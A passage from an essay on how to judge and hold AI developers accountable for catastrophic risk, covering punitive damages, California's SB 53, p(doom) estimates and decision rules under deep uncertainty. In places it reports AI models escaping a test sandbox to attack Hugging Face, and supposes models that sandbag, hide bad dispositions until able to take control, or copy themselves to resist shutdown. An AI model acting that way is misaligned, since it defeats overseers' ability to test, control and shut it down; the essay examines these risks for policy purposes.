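The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe that courts might not survive. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, the court should also make the developer pay for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe. This payment would be punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

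Suppose, to use invented figures, that releasing a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of damage and a one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people.

- The expected cost of the ordinary accident is $5 million (10% of $50 million).
- The expected number of deaths from extinction is 800. At $10 million each, that comes to $8 billion.
- Nobody can collect that $8 billion after an extinction, so the court has to collect it after the ordinary accident, which happens only one time in ten. It therefore awards $80 billion in punitive damages, along with the $50 million in compensation.

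Suppose the company could halve both chances by delaying the release, at a cost of $1 billion. Under ordinary liability, the delay would save it an expected $2.5 million, so it would release the model at once. Under Weil's rule, the delay would save it about $4 billion, so it would wait. The rule gives the company a financial reason to prevent a disaster for which no one could ever sue it.

This works like Lewis's lottery, with money in place of prison. If ten companies released equally dangerous models, on average one might have an accident and pay for the risks that all ten had taken. That company could complain that the other nine did the same. Weil's defenders can answer that each company faced the same expected damages when it chose to release its model. That answer is stronger here than it was for the gunmen, because the purpose of the damages is to make companies take care, and the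 award need not reflect how much blame the unlucky company deserves.

The rule's obvious weakness is how much the award depends on the estimated risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a million instead of one in ten million, the award should be $800 billion, and no jury could tell the two risks apart. Many experts think the danger is vastly greater than either. At a 1% chance of extinction, the same calculation gives $8 quadrillion, dozens of times what the whole world produces in a year. The rule can set damages for a very small risk of extinction, but for a risk as large as some heads of AI laboratories have acknowledged, it would amount to a ban that the court announced only after the release.

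American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 1,600 times the compensation. A cap of nine would reduce them from $80 billion to $450 million. Weil's defenders can point to a 1993 case in which the court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in 2007 the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not in the case, which in an extinction would be nearly everyone. Weil's rule would probably need new legislation, and the court might also have to change its position.

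The scheme also depends on small accidents that point to the larger danger. If a model behaved well until it could take control, a court would never have a chance to make the company pay for the risk. A company might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents, or to hide them, than to reduce the larger danger. A court could correct for prevention by raising the award as accidents became rarer, but only if it knew how rare they were. If Bonta is right about the 80 incidents and the 27 disclosures, courts can't count on knowing how many accidents occur.

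Somebody also has to sue. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil had in mind, a modest loss that revealed a much larger danger. Hugging Face, the only company that could easily have sued over it, preferred computing power to a claim for damages. Delangue was entitled to make that choice for his company, but the people whom OpenAI's next test might endanger had no say in it.

### Duties that apply before any harm

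The alternative is to require precautions in advance and penalise anyone who neglects them, whether or not harm follows. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and that it saves the cost of supervising everyone. He argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do, or would probably escape a suit. The builders of advanced AI know far more about their models than any official, which favours liability. But they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and for the worst harms this seems to settle the case for regulation. A government that sets the rules still needs the companies' knowledge, so it has to require them to disclose it.

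California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is largely an attempt to do that. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. These duties apply whether or not a company's models have caused harm. Developers must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident".

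Luck still matters under the law, because the definition of such an incident depends partly on the harm that results. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that the duty to notify covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but that the work isn't finished. European law may have a similar gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

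A law could instead require developers to report every escape from a test environment, harmful or not. Officials would receive many reports of trivial events and would need the expertise to pick out the serious ones. But in late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. With a 15-day deadline, California would have learned of this by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests.

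## Deciding when the odds are unknown

A law that applies before any harm occurs needs a standard for how much risk is too much, and so does anyone who wants to judge builders by their evidence instead of their results. Such a standard is fairly easy to apply when everyone knows the odds. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, both the physician and the people judging him knew that 8% of patients die from a bypass. But a critic could read every document that the AI laboratory's executives read before the release and still not know how large a risk they took.

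The executives face deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, this exists when experts or others with a stake in a decision don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Researchers disagree about all three in AI: whether training tends to produce models that seek power, how likely such models are to cause a catastrophe, and how many lives new medicines would have to save to be worth the danger.

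### How far apart the estimates are

People in the industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several guesses from well-known figures. Researchers have also surveyed larger groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026. An earlier project, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group were all experts in the field, and the "skeptical" group were mostly superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

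| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom" | 10–20% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
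| Skeptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

Some of the spread comes from people estimating different things. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the study counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. Definitions can't explain the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups, because both were forecasting the same event. The concerned group's estimate was about 167 times the skeptical group's.

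More evidence may not close that gap soon. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow their gap of 20 percentage points by about one point. Track records don't show whom to believe either. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

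Hinton says that anyone who offers a number for P(doom) is "just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is also skeptical, and suggests that people make up a number because keeping track of all the considerations is frustrating. Builders still have to decide what to do. A laboratory that wants to release its model can cite the skeptics. If a disaster follows, its accusers can cite the experts who were concerned, and both sides can claim to be judging by the evidence.

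Williams doubted that any rule could have settled beforehand whether Gauguin should leave, and Nagel never said how much risk success can justify. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed at least four standards that might help.

### Expected value on a best estimate

The most familiar standard is to make the best estimate of the probabilities and choose the option that does the most good on average. Suppose that releasing a model now would save 20 million lives through earlier cures, but might kill all eight billion people. The release is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below 0.25% (20 million divided by eight billion). The skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, applied to this one release, gives 9.6 million expected deaths, so the laboratory should go ahead. The concerned group's 20% gives 1.6 billion, so going ahead would be gravely wrong.

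In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". His conclusion depends on the difference between two guesses at small probabilities. By the same reasoning, he would have favoured stopping if he had put extinction at 3% and rescue at 2%.

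That December, Aaronson joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had found his 2% by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of about 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends would. That gives about 2.2%. But someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, which is about 25%, or eleven times as high.

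Expected value calculations also give strange results when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might live in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the figure to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. Häggström thinks the 8,000 deaths deserve serious weight, but he won't condemn a release on this calculation alone. With Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction could mean trillions of expected deaths, which would make it irresponsible even to cross a street.

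### A 2% risk taken thirty-five times

Someone might avoid these calculations by setting a limit on the risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats the figure more broadly, as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development.

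Aaronson was describing a single trade, and Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% each, 35 releases would carry a total risk of about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). Keeping the total to 2% would require a risk of no more than about one in 1,700 per release.

The 51% figure is correct only if each release carries an independent 2% risk. The 2% might instead be the chance that a whole family of models shares a fatal flaw, which the first release would reveal. Surviving that release would then show that the others are safe, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But if the danger grows as models become more capable, the total could be well above 51%. A laboratory that doesn't know which description is correct can't defend each release by saying that the release adds only a 2% risk.

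### Jonas's ban on staking humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas would have rejected Aaronson's trade on any terms. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed that a political leader might stake a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but never merely to improve things. He also thought that when predictions conflict, people should give more weight to the gloomy ones.

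Under this standard, a builder must stop if extinction is a serious possibility, and doesn't need to know whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. Arthur Compton recalled holding the atomic bomb to nearly the same standard, requiring the physicists to firmly rule out that it would ignite the air or the oceans.

No action is perfectly safe. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. So Jonas needs a threshold below which a possibility is too remote to count, which reopens the argument about probabilities. Refusing to build AI may also leave humanity exposed to other dangers. Aaronson thought that nuclear war, climate change and other threats already made an existential catastrophe this century much more than 2% likely, and he hoped AI might help.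 A builder who uses that defence should at least show how the model would reduce those dangers, because almost any ambitious project could conceivably help prevent a catastrophe.

### A justification for each person at risk

T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* suggests that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. This standard doesn't add up gains and losses across people, so a builder would need a justification that no person at risk could reasonably reject. A dying patient might gladly accept a 2% risk for the chance of a cure, but a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose, and better software for millions of other people would not justify imposing that risk on her.

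Scanlon's followers disagree about whether a person's complaint about a risk should depend on her prospects beforehand or on what finally happens to someone. If it depends on what finally happens, the standard might rule out air travel and vaccination, since both eventually kill someone. Johann Frick argued in 2015 for using prospects, which avoids this result. But then the builder needs to know each person's chances, which nobody knows.

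Comparing complaints one at a time also leaves out an important part of extinction, the loss of every later generation. The ten-year-old has much the same complaint about a 2% chance of dying alone as about a 2% chance of dying along with everybody else. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepted a similar conclusion in 2017, arguing that on Scanlon's theory extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who exist at the time. Most people probably think that losing the later generations would make extinction worse.

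A builder might try to get people's permission instead of guessing what they could reject. Giving everyone a veto would block nearly every large project. But according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a process without a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". People also need to know the risks to give informed consent, and a laboratory can't tell them their odds as a surgeon can.

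Häggström's alternative, democratic consent, has limits too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But a poll isn't a vote, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. Voters who disagree about the odds can still agree on a safeguard, such as forbidding a release until outsiders have examined the model. This may be the most useful kind of consent anyone can give under deep uncertainty.

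### Choices that hold up across many models

RAND recommends looking for policies that work acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one, and planning to adjust them as new information arrives. The table applies this approach to the invented release and shows expected lives saved compared with waiting. It also includes the option of a staged release, which saves only 15 million lives but cuts the risk of extinction to a tenth.

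| Choice | If the skeptics are right (0.12%) | If the concerned group is right (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10.4 million | −1,580 million |
| Staged release | 14 million | −145 million |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

A staged release is better than an immediate one whether or not the skeptics are right, so the laboratory can rule out releasing now. Waiting would lead to 14 million deaths if the skeptics are right, but a staged release would lead to ten times as many if they are wrong, so someone who wants to limit the worst possible mistake would wait.

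*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a way to make decisions without starting from a forecast. Planners of Boston's water supply might first decide that the reservoirs must meet demand with 95% reliability, then find which combinations of heat and low rainfall would make the existing system fail. Climate scientists need only judge how likely those conditions are, which is easier than predicting the whole climate. An AI laboratory could similarly start from the requirement that people must always be able to shut the model down. It would then ask what could prevent a shutdown, such as a model that copies itself elsewhere or behaves well only during tests, and look for evidence of each.

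Helgeson admits that this simple test loses information. A reservoir that just misses the target and one that runs dry both count as failures, and so would a brief escape and the end of humanity. A more serious weakness is that someone has to choose which futures to consider. If a careless rival would release its own model while the laboratory waits, waiting no longer scores zero, and releasing first may look better. Builders who want to continue have an obvious motive to include that future, and their critics have a motive to leave it out.

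The four standards let a critic examine an executive's reasoning as well as the result, though none of them resolves the disagreement about risk. An executive who chose the skeptics' risk estimate because it permitted the release, and never asked what would happen if it was wrong, reasoned badly by any of the four.

### Whether a risk wrongs people when no harm follows

Suppose a man finds a revolver, doesn't check whether it is loaded, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The revolver is empty, and the stranger never learns what he did. Has he wronged her?

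The philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that exposing someone to a risk does not in itself harm them. The stranger seems no worse off, since there was never a bullet that could have hit her. John Oberdiek replies that imposing a risk is like laying traps around someone, which takes away safe paths even if they never step in one. His account explains many cases but not this one, because the stranger was asleep and wasn't going anywhere.

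A better explanation is that people can wrong someone without harming them. The man treated the stranger's life as something he could gamble with for no good reason, and if she found out, she could rightly demand an apology. The benign future is very similar, since the model never had the dangerous disposition and nobody was ever going to die. If the executives had no adequate justification for the risk, they still wronged eight billion people, including the schoolchildren who later admire them.

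Taleb and Sandis (2013) go further in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, where they hold that some reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter even when nobody dies, because the driver is responsible for risking someone's death. One can believe that the man with the revolver wronged the stranger without accepting this, because shooting her would have wronged her in a second and much worse way. Not every risk wrongs the people exposed to it, either. A careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk, but they can accept the reason for it, and most of them benefit from other people's driving.

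### Consequences nobody could have foreseen

Even a builder who weighs every known danger will fail to foresee most consequences of the choice. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany a century before Christ who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, so their effects spread for centuries and we can foresee only a tiny part of them. If the rightness of an act depended on all its consequences, we would have almost no idea which acts were right.

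Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that unforeseeable effects matter less than they seem to for everyday choices. Helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but refusing to help might too. If we have no reason to think either is more likely, we can let those possibilities cancel out and decide by the effects we can foresee. She called this situation simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them, so the effects don't cancel out.

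Building transformative AI is a clear example of complex cluelessness, because there are detailed arguments both that it will cure diseases and that it will escape control. Greaves's reply therefore doesn't tell a builder what to do, but it helps to distinguish harms nobody could have foreseen from harms the builder could foresee. Nobody could blame executives if a model they released happened to introduce the parents of a future dictator, but people could blame them for a loss of control that their own safety team had warned them about.

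Caution can also have unforeseen effects. Aaronson thinks the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s helped bring about today's climate crisis by increasing the world's reliance on fossil fuels. He adds that if global warming turns out to prevent another ice age, they may have saved civilization. He can still fairly criticise their certainty, since they could have asked at the time what would replace the reactors.

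### Writing the reasons down beforehand

Hindsight makes it hard for anyone, including the builder, to recall how a risk looked before the result. The simplest remedy is to write down the estimates and the reasons for them before the decision. Under deep uncertainty, this record should give a range instead of a single number and explain why the builder relied on one end of the range and rejected the other.

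Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of smaller events can be scored. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if such an event happened at all, it would happen by 2031. A laboratory could make predictions much more often. Suppose it puts the chance of a model escaping at 5% before each of 20 tests. It should then expect about one escape. Five or more would happen in only about one in 400 such series if the estimate were right, so that result would give the laboratory good reason to distrust its other estimates too.

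The record should also name the findings that would show the choice was wrong. People should be able to discover these while there is still time to stop, unlike the defeat that Nagel thought would count against the Decembrists. If the physicists at Los Alamos had agreed in 1943 to reconsider once Germany could no longer build a bomb, Feynman would almost certainly have thought about whether to continue in May 1945.

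A stopping condition turns such a finding into a commitment. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which rated models from low to critical in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- weapons of mass destruction
- persuasion
- autonomy

The highest of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model. But OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and could revise them. Häggström notes that the 2025 version listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities the company was not yet testing for. He adds that staff must run a model inside the company to test it, which may already be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a test, so some stopping conditions have to apply before testing begins.

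Competition makes all these commitments harder to keep. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. One of its signers, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. A laboratory that can't stop alone could still publish the conditions under which it would stop if its rivals did too.

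Outside reviewers can check whether the laboratory is keeping its promises. It would make sense to include some who think the risk is tiny and some who think it is large. They probably won't persuade one another, since neither group in the adversarial collaboration moved much towards the other. But they could still tell the laboratory whether its decision makes sense only if one side is right.

### Accountability for process and for results

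Some experimental evidence supports holding people accountable for how they decide. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people were less likely to keep putting money into a failing product when they expected others to judge their decision process rather than the outcome. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that accountability for procedure improved people's judgments, while accountability for outcomes did not.

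A larger study, published in 2017 by Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, found benefits in accountability for both process and results. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time, but accountability for process led people to share more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters accountable for both gained some of each benefit.

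This is good evidence against ignoring results. But the forecasters answered many questions and could learn from their mistakes, whereas a laboratory head who causes extinction cannot. So it seems sensible to hold builders accountable for their results when these are frequent, as with predictions about escapes and failed safeguards, and for their decision process when a single bad result would leave nobody to learn from it.

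### When the process is a show

People who know that others will judge their process may just learn to produce impressive paperwork. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warned of this in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. A laboratory could decide to release a model and then ask its staff to write the reasons. It could also choose reviewers who always agree with it.

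Outsiders can look for signs that the review process ever constrains the builder. Suppose that one release in ten deserves to be blocked. Honest and competent reviewers would then approve 40 in a row only about 1.5% of the time. If a laboratory's reviewers have approved all 40, the laboratory may have been unusually careful, but quite possibly the reviewers can't say no. Outsiders can also look at what happened to employees who raised concerns. If *The New York Times* is right that OpenAI's executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule, that exchange is better evidence about the company's process than any published framework.

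### Builders who share the gains but not the losses

Taleb and Sandis would object to relying on process at all. They describe people who take risks at others' expense and then protest that they "acted on information we believed was correct at the time". If we judge executives by the evidence they had, they can use this excuse, and they know more about that evidence than anyone who might challenge them. Taleb and Sandis prefer the Babylonian law of Hammurabi, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder would know about a weakness in the foundations even if he could hide it from an inspector.

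Their mathematics shows why such people take worse risks. A fund manager, for example, might receive a tenth of every gain, pay nothing towards losses and be fired after the first loss. A cautious strategy gains $10 million in 60% of years and loses $10 million in the rest, so after the manager's share, the clients gain an average of $1.4 million a year. A reckless strategy gains $10 million in 90% of years but loses $200 million in the rest, so the clients lose an average of $11.9 million a year. The manager can expect 1.5 good years before the first loss with the cautious strategy and nine with the reckless one. The reckless strategy therefore looks better until it fails, and the manager can expect to earn about $9 million from it instead of $1.5 million.

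AI executives differ from the manager because they would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they stand to gain enormously while losing no more than anyone else. Someone who expects to become one of the richest and most admired people in history may accept a 2% risk of death that most other people would refuse. The executives would also probably survive a smaller disaster that killed a million people.

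If executives had to pay only after a disaster, their penalty would again depend on luck, and after the worst disaster nobody could collect it. Their pay could depend on their conduct instead. A company could hold their shares in a trust for ten years. Executives would forfeit the shares if outside reviewers found that they had hidden a warning or broken one of their own stopping conditions, even if the model turned out to be harmless.
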